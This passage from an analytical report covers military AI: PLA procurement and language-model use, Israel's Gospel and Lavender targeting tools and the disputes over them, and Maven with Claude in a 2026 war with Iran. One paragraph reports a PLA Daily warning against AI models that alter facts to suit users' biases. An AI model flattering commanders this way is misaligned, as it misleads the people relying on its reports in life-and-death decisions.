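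Apart from speed, AI could appeal to PLA leaders because a program doesn't take bribes or join a faction. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, raises the possibility that they could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers if corruption persists. Many armed forces are buying decision aids, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has a special interest in them because it doubts its own officers' judgment.

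Officially, however, AI cannot replace commanders. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searched the full text of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and narrowed them to about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

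Over the same years, the number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share containing the reassurance rose only from about 5% to 6%. The reassurance appeared more often mostly because the newspaper wrote more about AI. Still, the newspaper kept printing it through a period of great enthusiasm for the technology. The usual justification is the professional one that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Operational arguments of this kind outnumber arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one. Lim warns that they may also serve a political purpose, since defending the commander's role also protects the officer corps from interference. The counts depend on keywords, and articles in an official newspaper don't show what officers privately believe.

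Xi has been removing the commanders whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. On January 24, 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. This left the commission, which normally has seven members, with only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a specialist in internal discipline who has never commanded troops in the field. The Party promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo in October but filled none of the commission's vacancies, according to the Associated Press report *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (ABC News, 2026).

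Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his officers lies behind both the purges and the investment in AI, which may be Xi's "wager" that machines can make up for the officers he has lost. Lim doubts that this will work, because decision aids need accurate data. A commander who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to overstate his unit's readiness, and software trained on his reports will repeat the exaggeration and make it look precise.

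The problem would be worst in systems that draw on readiness reports, supply records and personnel files, and much less serious in software that recognises ships in satellite images. Lim found more than 100 articles in the *PLA Daily* that discuss AI and data integrity together, but none that link pressure on officers to bad data for military AI. Either the newspaper can't print such a criticism of Xi's campaign or its writers haven't made the connection, and Lim says open sources can't settle which. The leadership does know about false reporting, since disciplinary rules that the commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

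In June 2026 the newspaper also called for action against AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). Commanders whose subordinates already tell them only good news could get the same treatment from such models.

Lim's account of the data problem is more convincing than the claim about Xi's motives. The United States is also buying decision aids quickly, and it hasn't emptied its high command, so China's purchases alone don't show that it means to replace its commanders. One Chinese experiment went further than decision aids. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that in 2024 Chinese researchers described a virtual commander to which they had given "supreme command authority". It had that authority only in computer war games at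 a university in Shijiazhuang, where it filled in because too few human commanders were available.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The best public evidence of Chinese priorities comes from tenders, in which the PLA describes a product and invites companies to bid. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024, using keywords and one of OpenAI's language models to select them from a larger set and translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, looking for work on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and checked the Chinese originals.

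| Purpose | What the PLA asked for |
|---|---|
| Political warning | Software that collects reports of major events and predicts how they will develop |
| Control of aircraft | A system to direct more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles |
| Finding submarines | AI that recognises underwater targets in sonar data, and 3D images of small ones |
| Tracking satellites | Algorithms that calculate a satellite's orbit and notice when it behaves oddly |
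| Influence operations | A library for making fake video and audio, built from material in at least ten languages |
| Guarding bases | More than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses in a single order |

Most of the targeting tenders dealt with finding, fixing and tracking, while a few sought software to assess damage after a strike. Requests related to operations at sea were especially common, and the researchers link them to American strengths in submarines and surface ships that China would have to overcome in a war over Taiwan. Jones and colleagues call submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy. Together, the two studies suggest that many of these tenders reflect weaknesses in the PLA.

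The figure of 9,000 uses a definition of "AI-related" that includes hardware that may enable AI, as well as data collection and labelling. In the space tenders, the researchers couldn't always tell whether an "algorithm" used AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects. They did not count tenders by task because many were too vague. The figure excludes classified projects, and the public tenders include no major weapons.

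Many of the orders were small, with delivery in three to six months. The PLA appears to be trying many cheap prototypes and expecting some to fail. The pattern also fits the first phase that Sheng and colleagues describe, in which new tools go into an organisation that hasn't yet changed. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the products worked or whether any unit adopted them.

Contracts are stronger evidence than tenders because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that "nontraditional" vendors, most of them founded since 2010, won 764 AI-related contracts, more than either of the other two groups of suppliers in the study. CSET still judges that state-owned companies lead the field. The awards suggest that military-civil fusion, Beijing's wider policy of drawing on civilian industry, has brought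 in new firms. But newcomers still face obstacles, such as the requirement in many of the tenders that Probasco and colleagues read that bidders have been in business for at least three years.

### Chinese language models and American chips

The PLA has moved quickly to acquire commercial language models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, uses procurement documents to argue that the PLA is adopting models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The paper cites PLA experts who imagine using such models throughout command and intelligence. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports tenders to deploy models from Alibaba and iFlytek as well.

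A tender to install DeepSeek is better evidence of intended use than a journal article, but it doesn't show what the model will do. The model might translate foreign reports, answer questions about regulations or help plan a strike. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents and found that PLA affiliates wanted and used chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but it could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

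Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). If so, they benefited from these American models without needing the chips that trained them.

At least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to obtain advanced processors from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), another Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, names Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University among those that showed interest. Both belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", an elite group of universities that help the PLA. Probasco and colleagues also found tenders for Nvidia and AMD chips. These requests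 show that Chinese substitutes don't yet meet every need, but not how many chips arrived. Access to chips also limits some projects more than others, because training a leading language model takes enormous computing power, while a small program that recognises tanks can run on a modest processor inside a drone.

### Drones on parade

Unmanned systems are the most visible part of the programme. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed ground robots, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists tenders for commercial DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs.

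*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns lessons from drone warfare in Ukraine into training, purchases, hardware and changes to its forces. The PLA can copy a tactic within months this way, but its own crews will not have tested it in combat. Outside observers also can't tell whether a drone chose its own route or whether it would recognise a target through smoke and jamming, so China is trying to learn from people who know.

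The clearest signs of operational AI use are in influence campaigns. Beijing has spread disinformation about Taiwan's elections, and Probasco and colleagues cite reports that it now uses generative AI to do so. These campaigns fall short of the automated "cognitive" warfare described in Zhu's article, and nobody has shown that AI made them more persuasive.

### Bad data, weak tests and no recent war

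Chinese specialists have listed many of the obstacles. The experts quoted in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) worry about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses data, and about its ability to build high-end sensors. They also think its technical standards and testing are too weak. Some of their other concerns, such as keeping communications working in an intense war and making AI trustworthy, would be familiar at the Pentagon. The study by the National Bureau of Asian Research adds a shortage of talent.

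The concern about testing is more serious if training is unrealistic, because the PLA has few other ways to find out whether its systems work. Its exercises are often scripted or too easy, according to the CSIS findings in Ma (2026), *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. One Chinese scholar complained that training lacks the "smell of gunpowder", and Chinese studies have mocked heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style". Officers avoid risks because a single mistake can end a career. Software trained on data from such exercises would be fitted to an enemy who behaves predictably.

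Jones and colleagues interviewed military operators and officials from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India, Australia and the Philippines, many of whom have met the PLA at sea or in the air. They conclude that the PLA could struggle with unplanned, or "dynamic", targets. Observers told them that the Chinese air force hits stationary targets far better than moving ones. Jones and colleagues also describe falsified training certificates and maintenance records, and question whether the replacements for purged officers are as good at fighting. But by August 2026 newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026), while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts.

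*Peace Disease* deliberately looks for Chinese weaknesses, to balance studies that dwell on Chinese strengths, and much of its evidence comes from China's rivals. It acknowledges that the PLA has improved in almost every area and poses a formidable challenge. Better sensors and software could also reduce some of the failings it describes, including the trouble with moving targets.

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and its air force played little part. The air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967. American forces have not fought another major power recently either, as CSIS acknowledges. But they have used AI to help plan strikes against a real enemy, and there is no public evidence that the PLA has done so.

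## How has Israel built AI into targeting and command?

Israel developed its targeting software because it was short of targets. In earlier conflicts the Israeli air force ran out of them after a few weeks of fighting, according to RUSI, and in 2019 the government announced a directorate to produce more. In a 2021 book, "Brigadier General Y.S." complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and proposed a machine that could generate thousands of them during a war. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Before the war in Gaza, The Jerusalem Post reported that the IDF could double its bank of targets during a conflict.

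Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools that the IDF has used in Gaza. One tracks mobile phones to monitor whether people have left parts of northern Gaza. The other three help the IDF decide whom and what to attack, and when.

| System | Inputs | Output | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) | Many separate sets of intelligence data | Buildings and other sites that may have a military use | The IDF's own account and anonymous insiders |
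| Lavender | Insiders and outside researchers describe surveillance data on Gaza's whole population; the IDF describes existing intelligence on militants | A score for each person, or, according to the IDF, only cross-referenced records | Anonymous insiders, whom the IDF contradicts |
| "Where's Daddy?" | The locations of people already marked as targets, probably from their phones | An alert when the person arrives home | Anonymous insiders |

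The IDF says that people make every decision. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; updated October 2026) requires an intelligence analyst to identify a target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and an operational commander to decide whether to strike. For each strike, the IDF must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. No tool may be the sole basis for choosing a target. Much of the argument is about whether officers followed these written rules in the first weeks of the war.

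### The Gospel suggests places

The Gospel combines separate sets of data and points an analyst to objects that may belong to an armed group. For example, satellite images might show new ventilation pipes behind a workshop, an informant might have mentioned the street, and a phone linked to Hamas might often connect nearby. An analyst who sees only one of these facts may not find it suspicious. The software can combine all three and suggest the workshop, but the rules then require an analyst to examine the sources before calling it a target.

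The IDF first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. Common Dreams quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the IDF had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine "produced 100 targets in one day". He didn't say how many of the 100 turned out to be sound.

By November 10, 2023, 35 days into the war, the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza. Ben Daniel (2026) writes that this was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. The daily average was about 430, compared with fewer than 150 in 2014.

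The public figures don't show that the Gospel caused this increase, though people often credit it. At 100 targets a day, it would have supplied 3,500 in 35 days. Either it had become much faster by 2023, or most of the targets came from elsewhere, such as lists Israel had compiled before the war. The IDF has not published a breakdown of targets by source.

### Does Lavender predict who is a militant?

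The most detailed technical description of Lavender comes from two outside researchers, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak. In an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org (2026, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*), they say that the program scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely that person is to belong to an armed group or be close to one.

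They say it does this through "positive-unlabelled learning". Developers start with a small number of confirmed militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, because nobody has established whether they are militants or civilians. The program looks for patterns the confirmed militants share in data such as phone locations, payments, messages and family ties, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. A militant's brother who borrows his phone and visits the same houses could score very high.

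This method makes errors hard to count because the developers have no list of confirmed civilians to compare with the names the program flags. Someone has to investigate a sample of those names by hand.

Someone must also choose the score above which people are listed as militants. Suppose 1,000 people score above 80, and 950 of them are militants. Lowering the threshold to 60 might add another 1,000 people, of whom 600 are militants. The list would contain many more militants, but the number of people wrongly listed would rise from 50 to 450 with no change to the software. IEMed (2025) warns that even with accurate systems, a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

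Woodcock and Rehak rely partly on Abraham's reporting, so their account does not independently confirm it. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including low-ranking ones, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. After a check of a sample reportedly found about 90 percent of the names correct, the army let officers adopt the lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer reported usually spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

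The IDF rejects this description. In 2024 it told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. The IDF now also says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, and that a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target.

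The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan support the IDF on the last point. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they describe such tools as a "very preliminary" part of the process, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers carry out a closer analysis in a "target room".

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a database can store scores and a list of probable militants is not a list of confirmed ones, but they contradict each other on prediction. In September 2026, Israeli security officials told the news site Ynet that the military uses various algorithms to "incriminate" targets, with at least two people involved before any strike (Ben Kimon, 2026, *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א*, in Hebrew). The officials did not name Lavender, but their statement is hard to reconcile with a blanket denial that any AI system helps to identify militants.

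### What 37,000 names and 20 seconds add up to

If 10 percent of the 37,000 names Lavender marked for possible strikes were errors, 3,700 people were wrongly marked. That figure is not a death toll, because nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the IDF attacked, and later checks may have removed some of the mistakes. It also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died when the IDF attacked someone it had identified correctly, and there may have been far more of them.

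The error rate is uncertain. Abraham's sources said the sample contained several hundred names. If it contained 300, chance alone means the true rate could easily have been anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list. The checkers may also have compared the names with the same intelligence that went into the software, in which case they would have repeated some of its mistakes. An error rate can also rise after it is measured, for example if someone lowers the threshold or people start exchanging phones.

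Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in less than three days. If they spent an hour on each name, they would need more than 460 days. An army that wanted to use the whole list within weeks therefore had to employ many analysts or review each name very briefly.

The calculation doesn't show that officers reviewed every name this way. The 20 seconds come from one officer describing their own practice, and they exclude other people's work on the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that one of Abraham's own sources said a bombing was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". But the IDF's published rules also require an examination of the intelligence on the person, and nobody can do that in 20 seconds. If the officer's account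 is accurate, someone in the chain of command had relaxed those rules or was ignoring them. Automation bias would then hardly matter, because an officer who never sees the evidence has no basis for questioning the machine's recommendation.

### An alert when the suspect comes home

Abraham's sources said that the IDF systematically attacked suspected militants in their homes, usually at night with their families present, because it was easier to find them there. "Where's Daddy?" tracked people already marked as targets and sent an alert when they had entered the family home. A commander still had to authorise the strike after the alert.

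Lavender may mark the wrong person, and the alert tool adds a second source of error because the right person may leave home between the alert and the bomb. For example, if the IDF identified the suspect correctly in 90 percent of cases, the suspect was still at home when the bomb landed in 80 percent, and the two errors were unrelated, only 72 of every 100 strikes would hit a home with the intended militant inside. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that in many cases the target was not there. Striking sooner after the alert would reduce this error, but it would not prevent strikes on people Lavender had wrongly marked.

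The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. That denial covers only a policy on that scale, not whether the IDF bombs militants at home or has a tool for doing so. The IDF's published account of its technology discusses only the Gospel and Lavender. The IDF says that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets. On that view, whether it may attack a man at home depends on the harm it expects to everyone else in the building.

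### Twenty-four witnesses and a seven-point reply

The dispute grew in September 2026, when the documentary *NAZA*, named after the IDF's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, opened at the Venice Film Festival. The directors, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities because they feared retaliation. One officer described hundreds of cases of knowing that a family was going about its evening, with the television on or a baby crying, and then clearing the strike on them. Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional and not a by-product of the war against Hamas.

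The film adds detail and probably new witnesses, but it doesn't independently confirm the 2024 articles, because Abraham had already published some of this testimony in +972 and elsewhere.

The IDF replied first on September 11. The IDF said that nobody could verify whether the speakers had served or what they had done, and that only human personnel select and approve strikes. On October 1 it published a longer response with seven points, which Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reproduces:

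- Binding directives distinguish fighters from civilians, forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and require the IDF to reduce harm to them as far as feasible.
- The IDF has never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza that it expected to kill 500 civilians or anything close to that number.
- AI has never independently selected targets. Authorised intelligence officers identify them, other professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide.
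- The directives have never automatically authorised strikes that endanger a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.
- Lavender is a database that assists analysts and not a database of approved targets.
- An evacuation warning does not allow the IDF to strike an area while disregarding civilians who remain there.
- The IDF assesses the results of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and these assessments have led it to review hundreds of incidents.

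The IDF also argued that intelligence staff usually see only the early stages of the process, so an interviewee might remember a first estimate of the civilians near a target without knowing about precautions that commanders added later. i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) reports another complaint, that the film gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. But the IDF had not received a copy of the film and based its reply partly on the account of a representative who attended a screening. Ben Kimon's *'The film distorts reality'* (2026) reports that the IDF's chief lawyer, Itai Ofir, also dismissed the allegations in November as disconnected from reality.

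The Guardian, which produced the film and released it online on December 7, says some interviewees took part in several stages, including final approval. It says it checked their accounts against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). If some interviewees did take part in final approval, the IDF's objection about early stages cannot apply to every witness. The IDF has not released casualty figures for the disputed strikes or said how often officers overrode the tools' recommendations.

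The claim that commanders approved a strike with 500 expected deaths remains unproven. It comes from one interviewee, who did not identify the strike, and the IDF denies it outright. The claim that the IDF uses numerical limits of some kind is much better supported, because Israeli officers have confirmed it.

### Who set the limits on civilian deaths?

The 2024 sources said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant marked by Lavender, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. A senior military officer told Ben Kimon that collateral damage has several tiers, each needing approval at a higher level, but that they reach only the tens. The IDF similarly says that, under its regulations, a decision can go higher up the chain of command when the estimated harm passes certain thresholds. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human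 operatives, not AI* adds that a formula for acceptable civilian deaths is never meant to produce automatic approval.

The two sides agree that the IDF attaches numbers to expected civilian deaths, but disagree about how high the numbers went and how officers used them. Suppose the limit is 20 and the estimate for a house is 12. Under the same written rule, one officer may ask whether killing a junior fighter is worth 12 civilian lives and call off the attack, while another may approve it because 12 is less than 20. If the record of a strike showed only that it was under the limit, an investigator couldn't tell whether the officer had weighed the civilian deaths against the value of the target.

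No software sets these limits. A simple calculation helps to separate the effect of the tools from that of the policy. Let *N* be the number of strikes, *p* the share aimed at someone who is really a civilian, and *c* the average number of bystanders killed in each strike. If every strike kills its intended target, the number of civilian deaths is

*N* × (*p* + *c*).

When an army attacks people in crowded homes, the accuracy of its target list can matter much less than the number of bystander deaths it accepts per target. In a hypothetical example, with invented numbers that are not estimates for Gaza, 1,000 strikes with a 10 percent error rate and an average of five bystander deaths each would kill 100 misidentified people and 5,000 bystanders. Halving the error rate would save 50 people, while a stricter policy that cut the average from five bystander deaths to two would save 3,000.

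The software matters in this calculation mainly because it raises *N*, but it can also raise or lower *c*. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, told The Jerusalem Post that AI can help planners reduce harm, for example by attacking a building from the side that faces open ground. Software also helps produce the estimate that officers compare with the limit. According to a Washington Post report in the NZ Herald, the IDF uses machine learning to predict how many civilians a strike might affect. If such a program assumes that 80 percent of a neighbourhood has left, it may count a household of ten as two people. If all ten stayed, the strike could be approved even though it exceeds the limit.

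Ben Daniel argues that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to carry out killing they already intended. He cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting roughly 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel argues that AI then ended the shortage of targets and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

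If the story is accurate, it is good evidence that a lack of approved targets was holding the air force back and that leaders wanted to remove that restriction. It is weaker evidence for Ben Daniel's claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI, because Netanyahu was apparently willing to bomb without a list, and armies flattened cities long before they had such software. Ben Daniel also cites more than 72,000 deaths recorded by Gaza's Health Ministry by February 2026, and damage to about 193,000 buildings, 78 percent of all structures in Gaza. Those figures cover the whole war, and no public data identify which strikes began with a software suggestion.

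In an earlier investigation, from 2023, Abraham distinguished possible causes more carefully. He listed wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on civilian casualties and the use of AI as separate factors that appeared to have made the opening weeks so destructive. Officers also felt pressure from above, and one said superiors were always demanding more targets, according to Ynet. On this evidence, political and military leaders probably decided how many deaths to accept and whether to pursue junior militants in their homes, while the software let officers act on those decisions much faster and more often.

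Some evidence also suggests that the IDF has shown restraint. Defence sources told Ynet that officers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of the danger to civilians or hostages (*IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*). Without the number of targets they considered, outsiders can't tell whether the review was demanding, since 300 rejections would be 30% of 1,000 targets but only 1% of 30,000.

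### From scattered units to a new branch

While these tools were in use, Israel reorganised the offices that build military AI. On December 31, 2024, the Defence Ministry opened an AI and Autonomy Administration, its first new administration in more than two decades. It is part of the ministry's research and development directorate and brings together military technologists, academics, arms companies and start-ups. The ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025) describes its task as leading research, development and force-building for all branches of the military. The administration therefore helps to supply AI but does not choose targets. Eyal Zamir, then the ministry's director general and now the IDF's chief of staff, founded it.

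The administration's head, Yaron Sarig, told a conference in December 2025 that Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems", from drone swarms to ground robots, in what he called the first robotics war. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) does not say how many of these systems chose their own routes or targets. Some may have been ordinary drones with an automatic landing function. Sarig was also speaking to an audience that included investors and arms executives, so his figure cannot be compared with other countries' totals without a breakdown.

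The IDF's own main change came in December 2025 with Bina (Hebrew for "intelligence"), a division under a brigadier general known publicly only as "B." CTech's *IDF unveils new AI command* says that Bina will take over nearly all of the military's existing AI units, including Mamram, Matzpen and Shahar, along with a centre of excellence for AI and a school for programmers. Bina belongs to the directorate for communications, computing and cyber defence. The published list of absorbed units does not include Unit 8200, and the Intelligence Directorate, rather than Bina, still sets the binding rules for analysts who use the Gospel and Lavender.

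Bina's parent directorate has worked on command as well as targeting. It recently built a tool that transcribes the IDF's radio traffic in real time and stores the text in a database. A brigade commander who wants to know which company is short of ammunition can ask the system instead of waiting for a report, and officers say the answer often arrives within seconds. Most mistakes will be less dangerous than in targeting because the commander can radio the company to check, but a wrong answer about where friendly troops are would be much worse. Maj. Gen. Aviad Dagan, the head of the directorate, said the aim was to turn "one tank into a hundred tanks", according to Ynet's *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'*.

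Civilian technology companies matter to this work partly because reservists move between them and the army. Unit 8200 set up a centre, later known as the "Studio", that matches experts with AI projects. Ben Kimon says that many attempts to find targets with AI and facial recognition came from cooperation between the unit's soldiers and reservists employed at Google, Microsoft and Meta. The IDF has also sought commercial models. According to documents described by Common Dreams, a Google employee asked for access to Gemini in November 2024 on behalf of the IDF, which wanted to build its own assistant for processing documents and audio.

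In 2026 Zamir announced a new IDF branch for unmanned systems and AI. It is to oversee robots in the air, on land and at sea that work beside crewed units or on "independent missions". CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* reports that the IDF had completed the plans and would open the branch by early December. The IDF does not appear to have announced its opening by then. It also remains unclear whether the branch will command robots in combat or mainly prepare them for other units, and how it will divide the work on AI with Bina.

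### What Israel publishes about its rules

Israel has published much less than the United States about how its forces may use AI. The fullest official text on targeting is the IDF's explanation of the Gospel and Lavender, which summarises a standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate. The procedure binds all intelligence officers and defines which people and objects they may treat as targets. It also requires two human checks on each target. On paper, this makes it stricter about targeting software than US Directive 3000.09, which usually doesn't cover it.

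The IDF has released only a summary of its procedure, so outsiders can't see what evidence an analyst must record or whether the rules in October 2026 are the same as those in October 2023. The error rates, any score thresholds and the tiers for civilian harm are also secret. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel argues that officers must be able to understand and justify the Gospel's output to comply with the laws of war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge +972's claims, or others like them, without full access to the IDF's systems.

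Some secrecy is reasonable, since a militant who knew which habits raised his score would change them. But that doesn't explain why the IDF withholds totals, such as how many suggestions analysts rejected each month. Senior officers may have lacked some of this information too. A former senior military official said that intelligence reports to the leadership did not show whether a finding came from a human analyst or from AI, according to the NZ Herald. Two former senior officers also said an internal audit found that some of the IDF's Arabic-language tools misunderstood important slang. A commander who didn't know that a report relied on such a tool would have had no reason to ask for a second translation.

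## What did AI do in the 2026 war with Iran?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, US forces did much of their targeting through the Maven Smart System, which officers used to gather intelligence, rank targets and match them with weapons. There is fairly good evidence that Maven made this work faster, though nearly all of that evidence comes from the Pentagon and its suppliers. Outsiders know much less about how accurate Maven's output was or how much it affected the war.

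### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow effort to build software that would pick out the important moments in drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching the video for small signs of a threat, according to *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony by the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026).

An early trial of Project Maven's software in Somalia went badly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered as it recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. Maven gained ground after it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom analysts had missed, but Manson says it stayed "extremely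 shonky" for years. Shabibi (2026) finds in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the military introduced AI there, and finds no evidence that the early tools reduced it. The timing alone doesn't prove that the software caused the increase.

Google supplied some of the first technology and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over as the main contractor and built a single map-based display for information that officers had previously collected from many separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and only 3 percent analysing it. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

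Suppose a satellite image shows a vehicle that looks like a missile launcher. With Maven, the work might go like this:

1. Recognition software draws a yellow box around the vehicle, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.
2. The analyst checks the same spot on the map for radar readings, intercepted signals, friendly forces and civilians.
3. If officers nominate the vehicle as a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
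4. Once a commander approves the strike, an officer sends the order from the same screen and later looks at new images to judge the result.

CSIS based its description partly on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, so the description is better evidence of what Maven can do than of how officers used it in Iran.

### What Claude added

Computer vision, which works on images, produces the yellow boxes. Language models work mainly on text, and Maven has used one called Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Claude was still in use during the war, although the Pentagon was already trying to replace it because of a contract dispute.

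A language model lets an officer ask a question in ordinary English, such as which coastal missile batteries lie within range of a certain ship, instead of searching several databases. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that such models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. For example, a lorry outside a warehouse might be significant if it arrives before every missile launch, which a single image could not show.

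Accounts of what Claude did in Iran differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that it scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a larger role, saying that commanders use Maven and Claude to list targets by type, rank them, and draw up new lists after reading damage reports. The Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, cites reports that the military also used AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal.

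Some of these accounts may describe the same work. If an officer asks for every radar station in a province in order of importance, the model might search existing records and return 40 entries. It has then "generated" a target list, but analysts may have identified all 40 stations years ago. Inferring from intercepted messages that an unlisted building was a headquarters would be far more consequential. The public evidence doesn't establish how often Claude did this, if ever.

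The claims about speed are also hard to interpret. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. If the gains multiply, targeting became 50 times faster, but probably only in the steps the software handles. In a hypothetical ten-hour process with eight hours of searching and sorting, a 50-fold speedup would cut those eight hours to about ten minutes. Lawyers and commanders would still need the other two hours, so the whole process would be less than five times faster.

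Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said in that statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims can be true if the first describes a search or calculation and the second describes the work of a whole headquarters.

### A thousand, thirteen thousand and five thousand

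Three numbers appear in most accounts of the campaign, and they don't all count the same thing.

| Figure | Who supplied it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
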